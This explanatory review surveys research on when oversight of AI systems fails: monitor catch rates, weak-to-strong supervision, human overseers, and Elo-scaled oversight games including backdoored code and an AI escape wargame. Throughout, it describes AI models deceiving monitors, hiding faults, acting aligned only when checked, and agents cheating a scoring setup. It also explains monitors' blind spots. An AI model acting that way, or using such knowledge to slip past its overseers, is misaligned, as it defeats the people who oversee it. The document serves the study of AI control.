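# Estimating the capability level at which control of AI systems breaks down

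## What it means for control to break down

In AI safety research, control means keeping an AI system from causing serious harm by overseeing and restricting it, even if its aims are bad. Alignment, by contrast, is the effort to give a system good aims. A company that relies on control has to notice and stop its model's unwanted actions, but it does not have to know the model's aims. Control may break down if the model becomes much more capable than the people or systems monitoring it, and several research groups have tried to estimate the capability level at which this would happen.

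Other writers define control more broadly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, define it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines people as being in control when they can set goals and achieve them, whether or not they command any machine. By that definition, a society could lose a good deal of control by relying on AI for its decisions, even if an overseer had nothing to flag. The narrow sense is easier to measure because a test can score whether the overseer stopped the action.

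### Overseers and their errors

The overseer is the person or model that checks another model, called the overseen system, which is usually the more capable of the two. The capability gap is the difference in capability between them. A gap of "two" or "400" has meaning only on a stated scale, such as a chess-style rating or the length of task each can complete.

An overseer can look diligent and still miss defects, so activity and confidence are poor measures of what an overseer catches. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work with little guidance. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their detection of defects varied a lot.

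Two rates measure an overseer's performance. The false positive rate is the share of innocent runs that the overseer wrongly flags. The catch rate is the share of unwanted actions that it flags at a fixed false positive rate. The catch rate is meaningless without the false positive rate, because an overseer that flags every run catches every unwanted action. Automated overseers typically give each run a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) treats false alarms and missed detections as the type I and type II errors of classical statistics: a threshold that makes the monitor flag more readily also raises the risk of false alarms.

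METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had one model monitor another in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). The monitor read the record of the other model's run and estimated the probability that it had pursued something other than its assigned task. METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. With 120 innocent runs, only about six determine where that threshold falls, so a catch rate that looks precise can depend on very few runs. In the worst cases, METR's confidence intervals spanned around 50 percentage points.

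A 5% false positive rate may still be too high for real use. At that rate, a company with 10,000 innocent runs a day would send 500 of them to reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until review becomes reflexive. A real deployment would probably need a threshold that flags fewer innocent runs than METR's, and would then catch less than the test suggests.

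Control also depends on what the overseer can read. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. When METR hid this text from monitors, they caught OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, in 52% of the runs where it had completed a hidden side task, compared with 80% when they could read it. METR could see only summaries of the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate was 72% without them and 78% with them. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how easily they can detect a system's unwanted behaviour from what it writes and does. These figures warrant some caution because METR has corrected them twice. Until July 2026, the published gain for GPT-5 was 58 percentage points, not 28.

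Elicitation is the effort made, by prompting or training, to bring out a model's best performance on a test. METR's agents had little of it; nobody had trained them for this kind of concealment, and GPT-5 often acted conspicuously even with its reasoning hidden. METR thinks more elicitation could improve the agents substantially, but that better prompting would also help the monitors. A catch rate therefore describes one pairing of models at one level of elicitation, and more elicitation could raise or lower it.

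### Where the breakdown point lies

Suppose a researcher has measured oversight at several capability gaps and drawn a curve through the results. Write S(g) for the chance of successful oversight at gap g, and ε for the tolerance, the largest chance of failure that somebody is prepared to accept. The breakdown point g* is the gap at which the curve crosses the tolerance:

S(g*) = 1 − ε

The curve comes from measurement. The tolerance comes from a judgement about how bad a failure would be, and no experiment supplies it.

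The answer also depends on how many attempts the overseer faces. If it catches each attempt independently with probability c, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts is 1 − cⁿ. At a 95% catch rate, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. False alarms accumulate in the same way. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses the same formula for the chance that a screening system flags at least one innocent person. At a 5% false positive rate, 14 independent innocent runs are more likely than not to produce at least one false alarm.

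The table shows both effects. The one-attempt column is invented for illustration, and the other columns follow from it by arithmetic.

| Capability gap (arbitrary units) | Chance of catching one attempt | Chance of catching all of 14 | Chance of catching all of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 87% | 37% |
| 2 | 95% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 80% | 4% | about 0 |
| 4 | 50% | about 0 | about 0 |

For the same models, the gap at which control breaks down depends on the tolerance and the number of attempts. With a tolerance of 5% and a single attempt, it is 2. Raising the tolerance to 20% increases it to 3, but allowing 14 attempts at that tolerance lowers it to between 1 and 2.

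The 51% figure assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, which is a strong assumption. A monitor with a blind spot may miss the same trick every time and catch every other trick every time. A system that picked one trick at random and kept repeating it would then have a 5% chance of getting through, however often it tried. A system that could find out which actions go unflagged would do much better than 51%. The figure also assumes that the system can continue after being caught. If the first catch led to a shutdown and one miss were enough for disaster, the overseer would lose only by missing the first attempt, which again has a probability of 5%. The 51% figure fits better where a company runs many copies of a model and treats each flagged run as an isolated fault.

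Repetition can even favour the overseer, because some harmful projects take many steps and each step is another chance to detect them. Radar engineers rely on the same effect. In *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025), a detector that spots a ship 36.9% of the time on one look reaches 99% over ten looks, provided one detection is enough. Accepting a single detection also increases false alarms. Whether repetition helps the overseer depends on whether the harm requires a single miss or a miss at every step.

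Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put the single-miss case in terms of time. Suppose an occasion for failure arises at regular intervals τ, each carries a probability p of failure, and any failure is permanent. The probability of still having control at time t is then

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

and control has a half-life, as a radioactive substance does:

t½ = τ · ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

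At p = 5% the half-life is about 13.5 intervals, which is why the cumulative chance of failure passes 50% at the fourteenth attempt in the example. Under this formula, lowering p or making the dangerous occasions rarer would keep us safe for longer. Engels and colleagues think that wise policy and system design might make those occasions much rarer.

### Capability, gap and date

Someone who asks when control will fail may want a capability level, a capability gap or a date. Discussions often conflate the three, but converting one into another requires further assumptions.

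An absolute capability level is probably the least stable measure of when control breaks down, though it is the most natural one to ask for. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts do not know which combinations of capabilities would let a system undermine human control, and the capabilities required vary with the tools the system can use and the safeguards around it. Better safeguards raise the level required, and some AI progress may itself produce better safeguards. A claim that control fails at a given level therefore holds only for a particular overseer and setting.

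Defining breakdown by the gap between the AI's and the overseer's capabilities allows for an overseer that improves. Engels and colleagues model the chance of successful oversight as a function of both. A critical gap measured on today's models applies to later ones only if a gap of the same size weakens oversight equally at every capability level, which has to be shown by experiment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a much broader gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_control(t) covers everything that developers, governments, institutions and technical systems can do to prevent harm. A widening G does not by itself establish that control is inadequate. The paper offers no universal safety threshold, and a gap that holds steady may already be too wide.

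Estimating when control will break down requires the critical gap and forecasts of how fast both the overseen systems and their overseers will improve. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also made its view of timing depend on the pace of progress. It concluded that nobody could rule out the necessary capabilities arriving within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but that they were unlikely to arrive that soon otherwise.

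A system can pass the breakdown point without immediately causing a disaster. Past that point, the overseer no longer provides the assurance expected of it, but a well-behaved system might cause no trouble for years. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes the capability to undermine control from the propensity to use it, and reserves "loss of control" for AI operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it.

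### Sudden failure or slow decline

Some oversight curves may drop sharply, with near-perfect success up to a certain gap and near-certain failure just beyond it. In that case, people can disagree about the tolerance and still roughly agree on the breakdown point. On a shallow curve, the breakdown point depends heavily on the tolerance, so two groups with identical data can publish very different thresholds. The drop also becomes steeper when oversight has to catch more attempts. In the table, as the gap grows from 1 to 3, the chance of catching a single attempt falls from 99% to 80%, but the chance of catching all of 14 attempts falls from 87% to 4%.

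Oversight can also weaken while the AI system's capability stays the same. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes one form of this, "oversight saturation", in which agents work faster than people can review, reviewers come to trust the output, and over time they may lose the skills to check it. This can happen long before any failure is visible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also argues that people can lose degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence, and EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* models the problem as a contest of rates, with no single point on a capability scale. A laboratory curve measured with a fresh, attentive overseer could easily place the breakdown point at a higher capability level than it would be after a year of routine use.

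### Why researchers want a number

Engels and colleagues observe that most guarantees about weaker systems overseeing stronger ones have been qualitative, while other dangerous technologies have quantitative standards. They say the United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour and nuclear reactors to have a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year. They want a comparable figure for the probability that powerful AI escapes human control, which they call the Compton constant. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story the paper calls apocryphal, he and his colleagues put the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000, and he supported the test on that basis. There is no such agreement about AI, and the estimates Engels and colleagues cite range from negligible (Yann LeCun) through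 10–20% (Dario Amodei) to loss of control as the default outcome (Geoffrey Hinton).

The ambition seems right, but the standards are softer than "requires" implies. For reactors, the paper cites Travers's *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001), a staff proposal to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It describes the 1 in 10,000 figure as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" and its safety goals as "not limits, but goals". For aircraft, the paper cites a progress report on an agency goal. At least one binding aviation rule uses words instead of a number. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one not anticipated during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type.

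That definition covers the whole fleet over its whole service life. A catch rate describes single attempts, so keeping the total risk low requires a much lower miss rate per attempt. An overseer that faced one independent attempt a day, and had to keep the chance of any miss below 1 in 10,000 per year, could miss only about 1 attempt in 3.65 million. A test with about a hundred runs cannot come close to demonstrating a miss rate that low.

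A deeper difference is that the reactor goals exclude sabotage, because the Commission saw no basis for measuring its risk, while AI control exists to handle sabotage. A capable system with bad aims might time its failures to go unnoticed, which a cooling pump cannot do. Travers also separates uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about the model itself, which includes the possibility that the analysis has left something out. For a breakdown point, the parameters include the measured catch rates. More test runs will make those rates more precise, but will not show whether the curve keeps its shape beyond the models tested, or whether a future system could use a method of evasion that nobody thought to test.

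## How well weaker judges have supervised stronger models

The most direct way to draw an oversight curve is to keep one weak overseer fixed, pair it with a series of stronger models, and plot its success against the capability gap. Many experiments use a small AI model in place of a human overseer, which is cheap to run and lets researchers choose how weak the overseer is. Human overseers cost more to test, but results from them matter more because human ability does not grow as models improve.

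### Weak models as teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They trained a small language model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a much larger model, the student, on these labels. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the larger model on the correct answers. That copy's score, the strong ceiling, shows how well the student could have done with perfect supervision.

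Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60%. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the errors, would recover 0%.

PGR is a ratio, so it can stay the same while the student falls further short of the ceiling. With a supervisor at 40 and a ceiling at 80, a PGR of 60% puts the student at 64, which is 16 points short. If the supervisor were only 20 points below the ceiling, the same PGR would leave the student 8 points short. PGR also measures how well a supervisor teaches, not how well it monitors. A student can learn to avoid its supervisor's mistakes even if the supervisor would never notice the student misbehaving, so PGR is only indirect evidence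 about a catch rate.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, and the effect of the compute gap between supervisor and student differed by task. On 22 sets of language questions, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over 50%. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less. Recovery could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest supervisors. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20% even when the compute gap was fairly small. This is probably the most worrying of the three results, because companies train chatbots on predictions of this kind.

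The training method mattered at least as much as the gap between supervisor and student. When Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels, median recovery on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the largest student. The same change slightly hurt smaller students. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that recovery in image recognition fell steadily as the gap widened, which is the more intuitive pattern.

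Theoretical work has since tried to explain where the gains stop. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the limits come mainly from the weak model and the training objective, and a student that trains too long on weak labels learns their errors. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the student improves at first and then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that an intermediate number of labels works best, and cites large experiments in which adding more eventually eliminated the gain. Two laboratories could therefore report different recovery rates for the same pair of models because one used more labels.

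The largest practical change since 2023 is that better methods can recover much more of the gap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a student with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) on labels from a supervisor with 0.5 billion. Two researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of predicting which chat replies people prefer. After five more days, the copies reached 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on judging maths solutions and 47% on judging code.

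The success did not carry over to a full-scale model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the detailed account of the same work by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that one of the agents' better methods gained half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew too little out of the model and that the limit is not fundamental. Even so, the 23% and 97% results came from the same two models, so a breakdown point estimated from the first figure would have needed revision within a week.

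### A small monitor in a negotiation

*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model can catch another model concealing a fact, a task closer to control. One AI agent tried to sell a used car to another. The seller had been told that the transmission was starting to fail and would cost about $6,000 to replace, and instructed to conceal this. The buyer had only public facts such as the mileage, the asking price of $12,600 and a market valuation. A third model, with 2 billion parameters, read the seller's chain of thought and messages, and warned the buyer whenever it judged that a message hid or contradicted something important.

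The experiment had ten conditions of 100 negotiations each. The sellers were two Qwen models, with 2 billion and 235 billion parameters, and another large model, Kimi K2.6. The monitor stayed the same throughout. It raised 179 alerts about the small seller and between 83 and 108 about the larger ones.

Oversight may have weakened as the gap widened. Coffey and colleagues suggest that the larger sellers may have overwhelmed the monitor with long reasoning or disguised their deception better, though they say this needs further testing. Their hand review of 20 alerts per seller weakens the case, because many of the alerts about the small seller were wrong, partly because it sometimes got its role wrong. The table's last column multiplies the number of alerts by the share that proved correct.

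| Seller | Buyer | Alerts in 100 negotiations | Correct in the hand check | Implied correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | Qwen 2B | 179 | 65% | 116 |
| Qwen 235B | Qwen 2B | 108 | 90% | 97 |
| Qwen 235B | Qwen 27B | 103 | 90% | 93 |
| Qwen 235B | Qwen 235B | 83 | 90% | 75 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2.6 | 96 | 95% | 91 |

With the same small buyer, the count drops from 116 to 97 instead of from 179 to 108. Even that drop may not be real, because a sample of 20 alerts with 65% correct is compatible with a true share of about 43% to 82%, which is enough to erase the difference. Changing only the buyer changes the count about as much as changing the seller does.

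A more basic problem is that nobody counted the deceptions the monitor missed, so the study gives no catch rate at any capability gap. The number of alerts also depends on how long the agents talk, because the monitor has fewer messages to flag when a buyer walks away early.

The alerts changed buyers' behavior. When the 27-billion-parameter buyer faced the largest Qwen seller, it walked away from about 8% of negotiations without the monitor and 41% with it. Coffey and colleagues ran no significance tests, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Telling the seller about the monitor raised walk-aways further, to 56%, while the number of alerts barely changed. The smallest buyer still bought the car in most negotiations despite the warnings. How buyers respond may matter more for control than the number of alerts, because a correct alert can fail to prevent harm if the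 stronger model can persuade the recipient to ignore it.

### People as overseers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked whether people can do better than accepting a model's answer. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5 before giving a final answer, and they knew that it was usually but not always right. Its first answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after consulting the model. They would have got 75% if they had always accepted its first answer.

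By that comparison the human overseers made the results worse, but accuracy combines two kinds of error. Each participant saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, which in the terms used for monitors is a catch rate of 38%. The overall accuracy implies that they also failed to accept roughly 18% of the model's correct answers, which is their false positive rate. They introduced more errors than they corrected because the model's correct answers were three times as common as its wrong ones. The same performance could be useful where a missed act of sabotage would do far more harm than a false alarm.

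The 38% probably overstates the participants' ability. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In just 40, participants reached it by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the model told them. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competently deceptive model.

Their second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. All saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. The group with suggestions got 73% right and the group without them 74%, a difference well within chance. After their research, both groups had become more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

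In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a model did better than either people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that participants had probably benefited from knowing things the model did not. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for more than one turn did worse. If people mainly helped by supplying knowledge the model lacked, they will help less as models learn more, which is one way a human overseer of fixed ability could become less effective.

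In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and contained a silent defect that the checks did not reveal in the other two. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%).

The paper distinguishes between how well people think they are overseeing an agent, what they do, and whether they find and fix the defect. On 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, participants saw their results. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed.

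In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond what the task required. They examined a risk that mattered for the task in 40 cases, produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, and recognised the defect in 30. Participants therefore produced the evidence they needed about half the time, though a few then misread it, so the paper's conclusion that they never produced it is too strong.

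These data also provide something like a human oversight curve, since the agent was fixed while the overseers' skill varied. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the slope is uncertain. Success varied even more by task, from 8% on the hardest defect to 75% on the easiest. A study that used only one of those two tasks would have estimated a very different breakdown point.

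### Few points, willing students and known answers

Such a curve can show that a particular overseer, using a particular method, does better or worse against stronger models on one task. There is often little evidence for its shape. The negotiation study has only three sellers, and each study of people held the model's strength fixed. *Confirmation bias* does cite a result from Khan and colleagues (2024), who varied the model's strength and found that when a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, stronger advisers won more agreement and made judges less accurate. The 2023 experiment at OpenAI has many more data points, but its strongest student was GPT-4.

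The students in the weak-to-strong experiments also had no incentive to exploit their supervisor's blind spots. Burns and colleagues warn that their setting may be too easy in two ways. A future model will probably have a detailed representation of how people judge answers, so it could more easily learn to give the answer a person would approve of instead of the true one. Their students had also been trained on a lot of human writing about the tasks they were to learn, and superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. Yang and colleagues (2025), whose work Coffey and colleagues summarise, found that strong models could appear aligned where a weak supervisor was able to check them and misbehave where it was not, and that this grew worse as the capability gap widened. The debate game of Engels and colleagues addresses part of the problem by making the stronger model an opponent.

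Finally, all of these experiments used problems whose correct answers were already known. Burns and colleagues scored their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. On those tasks, using the correct labels to decide when to stop training added 15 percentage points to recovery compared with training to the end. Anthropic's agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor. The researchers spotted this and disqualified the result. People supervising a model on problems they cannot solve would have no correct answers to help them choose a method, decide when to stop training or notice such a trick, so they would probably achieve lower recovery rates than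 those published.

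## Elo ratings for overseers and the systems they watch

Most of the experiments above fix either the overseer or the overseen system and vary the other. Engels and colleagues varied both by having 14 language models play adversarial games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. Each model played both roles against the others. They turned the results into Elo ratings, like those used for chess players. The ratings yield one curve for skill at overseeing and another for skill at evading oversight, and the two curves can be used to calculate a breakdown point, even for pairs of models that never played each other.

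### Two ratings for each model

In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win. Engels and colleagues recorded how often each overseer beat each overseen model, then gave every model two oversight Elo ratings, E_G for its play as overseer and E_H for its play as the overseen system. (The letters stand for "Guard" and "Houdini", the paper's names for the roles.) The overseer's predicted chance of winning is

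p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

If the two ratings are equal, the overseer's chance of winning is 50%. If the overseer is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 1/(1 + 10), or 1 in 11. At 800 points behind, it is 1 in 101.

The Elo formula also gives the rating lead an overseer needs to keep its failure rate at a tolerated level ε, which is 400 · log₁₀((1 − ε)/ε). A tolerance of 20% requires a lead of about 240 points, 5% about 510 and 1% about 800. An overseer with the same rating as the system it watches fails half the time, so any sensible breakdown point comes well before the overseer's and system's rating curves cross.

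To find the ratings, Engels and colleagues maximised the sum, over all pairs, of

p̂ · log p + (1 − p̂) · log(1 − p)

where p̂ is the win rate they observed and p the one the formula predicts. They repeated the fit on 200 random resamples of the data to see how much the ratings moved. Only differences between ratings count, because adding 100 points to all of them changes no prediction.

The method summarizes the 196 pairings of 14 models with 28 ratings, which works only if a single number captures a model's skill in each role. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) states the exact condition for ordinary Elo, where all players compete in the same role: the log odds of A beating B and of B beating C must add up to the log odds of A beating C. Rock-paper-scissors violates this condition. All three moves would earn the same rating, so Elo would predict an even match between rock and paper, though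 paper always wins. Milder violations may be more common. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games tend to have a consistent order of strength but still don't meet the condition. In such a game, Elo could rank the overseers correctly but get their win rates wrong, and the breakdown point depends on those win rates.

A rating also depends on how much computation a model may use. Suppose one player makes ten independent attempts at a task and submits the best, while an equally good rival makes a single attempt. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the rival wins 1 time in 11, exactly as if it were rated 400 points lower. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this gain of 400 points per tenfold increase in compute as a yardstick for AI agents. An overseer or the system it watches might therefore gain hundreds of points without any change to the underlying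 model, if it could make repeated attempts and tell which was best.

### From general Elo to oversight Elo

To predict how future models will do, Engels and colleagues linked oversight Elo to a measure of broad ability, which they called general Elo. They took these ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The models in the study ranged from 1103 for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Under the Elo formula, that 274-point difference implies that voters would prefer the stronger model about 83% of the time.

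They expected the link to have three parts. Below some general Elo g₁, a model is too weak to play the game at all, like a toddler at chess, and small improvements make no difference. Above a higher level g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows, as two perfect players do at noughts and crosses. Between the two, skill rises in a straight line:

E(g) = E₁ for g ≤ g₁
E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) for g₁ < g < g₂
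E(g) = E₂ for g ≥ g₂

The slope α is (E₂ − E₁)/(g₂ − g₁). At a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 100 points of general Elo gains 50 points of oversight Elo.

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs competed. As expected, the ratings were flat among the weakest models, then rose, then flattened once models had found the winning strategy.

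This was an easy test for the theory, because a game with a perfect strategy is bound to have an upper plateau. Oversight may have no upper plateau, or may have one far above the level of today's models. For the oversight games, Engels and colleagues compared a straight line with versions that add a lower plateau, an upper plateau or both. They chose the version with the lowest Akaike information criterion, 2(k − ln L), where k is the number of fitted parameters and L measures how well the curve fits. An extra plateau therefore has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for its added parameters. No method of this kind can detect a plateau that begins beyond the strongest model tested.

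Chatbot Arena is a questionable measure of general ability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Even identical versions get different scores by chance, so picking the highest inflates the rating. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points, more than a third of the range across the 14 models that Engels and colleagues used. Google and Meta made 11 of those models. This doesn't prove that those 11 ratings are inflated, but the published margins of error, 8 points at most, would not reveal any inflation.

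A second objection draws on *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which concludes that preference leaderboards capture how persuasive a model's output is to typical users, not how well the model performs over long, consequential tasks. If so, general Elo might be linked to success at a game of persuasion partly because both measure persuasiveness. This doesn't seem to justify dismissing the ratings entirely, since Arena ratings also tracked success at the counting game, where there was nobody to persuade. However, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that some weaker models strayed from the expected curve in that game, possibly because Arena ratings reflect what people like as well as intelligence.

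Random noise in general Elo makes a fitted slope look shallower than it is, but it should flatten the overseer's slope and the overseen system's slope by roughly the same factor, because the same models supply both. Conclusions about which slope is steeper are therefore fairly reliable despite these errors, and much more reliable than a breakdown point stated in Arena points.

### Four oversight games

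Engels and colleagues then fitted the two curves for four games.

| Game | Overseer | Overseen system | As general Elo rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers | One secret mafia member | Both improve, the overseer faster |
| Debate | A judge | Two debaters | The overseer improves, the debaters do not |
| Backdoor Code | A code reviewer | A programmer who hides a fault | Both improve, the overseen system faster |
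| Wargames | A monitor | An AI trying to escape | The overseer improves, the overseen system hardly does |

In three of the four, general ability helps the overseer more, which is encouraging. Each result has its own complications, though.

In Mafia, the mafia member secretly eliminates a villager each night, and by day the survivors discuss who the mafia member might be and vote someone out. As models' general Elo rose, they got better at both deception and detection, but detection improved faster. Engels and colleagues tested only one arrangement of players and warn that others might scale differently.

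Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, stripped Mafia down to a single conversation. A detective knows who the mafioso is and says so, the mafioso denies it, and a villager has to decide whom to believe. From 14,000 games among ten models, they found that the mafioso's chance of winning, p, roughly follows

ln(p/(1 − p)) = v(m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d the detective's skill at disclosing the truth and v the villager's skill at detection. On combinations held out of the fit, the formula cut the prediction error by 76.6% compared with always guessing 50%.

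Here the overseer's skill multiplies the difference in skill between the other two players, whereas the Elo formula adds it. If the detective is one unit better than the mafioso, the mafioso wins 50% of the time against a villager with v = 0, 27% with v = 1, and 12% with v = 2. If the mafioso is one unit better, it wins 50%, 73% and 88% of the time against the same three villagers. The villager who responds most to what it hears therefore does best against a poor liar and worst against a good one. A single Elo rating cannot represent this, because Elo assumes that a higher-rated overseer does better against every opponent. The multiplicative formula fit least well where the mafioso was most likely to win, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

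The ten models also differed in ways that general ability did not explain. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, voted correctly in 85.7% of games, while Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, did so in 50.6%, about the rate expected by chance. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) also detected no ordering by capability among nine monitors, though a sample that small could reveal only a large effect. Oversight may still improve with general ability on average, but a company choosing an overseer would need to test the particular model.

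All the players in these games were AI models, and people may be easier or harder to catch. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games among copies of GPT-4o with 28 games among people. An automated detector identified the mafia less accurately in the models' games. Kao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were better at deception, but the detector would also have been less accurate if the villagers' remarks had revealed less.

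Debate gave the most favourable result. Two models argued for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decided which was right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges with higher general Elo did better, while the debaters' general Elo made no difference. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth, BoolQ, the general Elo of judges and debaters made little difference. Each set contributed only 20 questions. The result for debaters contrasts with Khan and colleagues' finding that a stronger adviser arguing alone for an assigned answer makes judges less accurate. When both debaters improve, the one defending the truth also gets better, so the gains may cancel out. That protection disappears if the debaters cooperate to fool the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues leave aside.

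Part of the judges' slope may come from what they knew before the debate. A stronger model probably knows more of the answers already, and a win rate doesn't show whether a judge learned from the arguments or ignored them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) addresses this by measuring each judge's accuracy beforehand and using the same debater throughout. The finding in its title counts against using small models as stand-ins for human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with showing the judge only the answer and with having a single adviser argue for it, and its results are more encouraging for weak AI judges. The two papers gave their judges different tasks, so both may be right.

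Backdoor Code is the only game in which the overseen side gained more from general ability than the overseer did. The overseen models started from a low base, and even the strongest did not clearly beat the weakest reviewers more than half the time. Stronger models won more often because they produced more working cases, but those cases were no better hidden than the working cases of weaker models. A model that failed to produce a working case lost automatically, so the slope partly measures general programming ability. Extending the steep line indefinitely would be a mistake, because this kind of improvement must stop once nearly every case works.

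The game also has no penalty for false alarms. In the procedure Engels and colleagues describe, reviewers judged only programs with a planted fault, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have won every time.

Wargames is a collaborative fiction game in which one model plays an AI trying to escape and another plays a monitor trying to contain it. Over five rounds, each submits five actions. A third model, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the events and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. Each pair of models played 50 times. The paper describes the escaping side's rating as mostly constant, but in a shorter summary Engels and colleagues write that it rises, though more slowly and less cleanly than the monitor's. The monitor's slope is steeper in both descriptions, but even a small upward slope for the escaping side could matter a lot over a large extrapolation.

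The narrator may be responsible for some of the flatness. For example, it introduced the same fictional scientist in about 12% of the stories, and its own assessment was that all the models used similar strategies. Engels and colleagues tried to make the escaping side's ability matter more by limiting the number of actions and telling the narrator to be strict, but this had little effect. They also note that writing a good escape plan is very different from carrying one out.

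### Why the gap alone does not fix the breakdown point

The slopes determine whether a given capability gap stays equally safe as models improve. In a hypothetical game, an overseer with general Elo g has skill 200 + 0.5g, and an overseen system with general Elo g has skill g. At g = 0, the overseer has a 200-point advantage, but its skill rises half as fast as the system's as general Elo increases.

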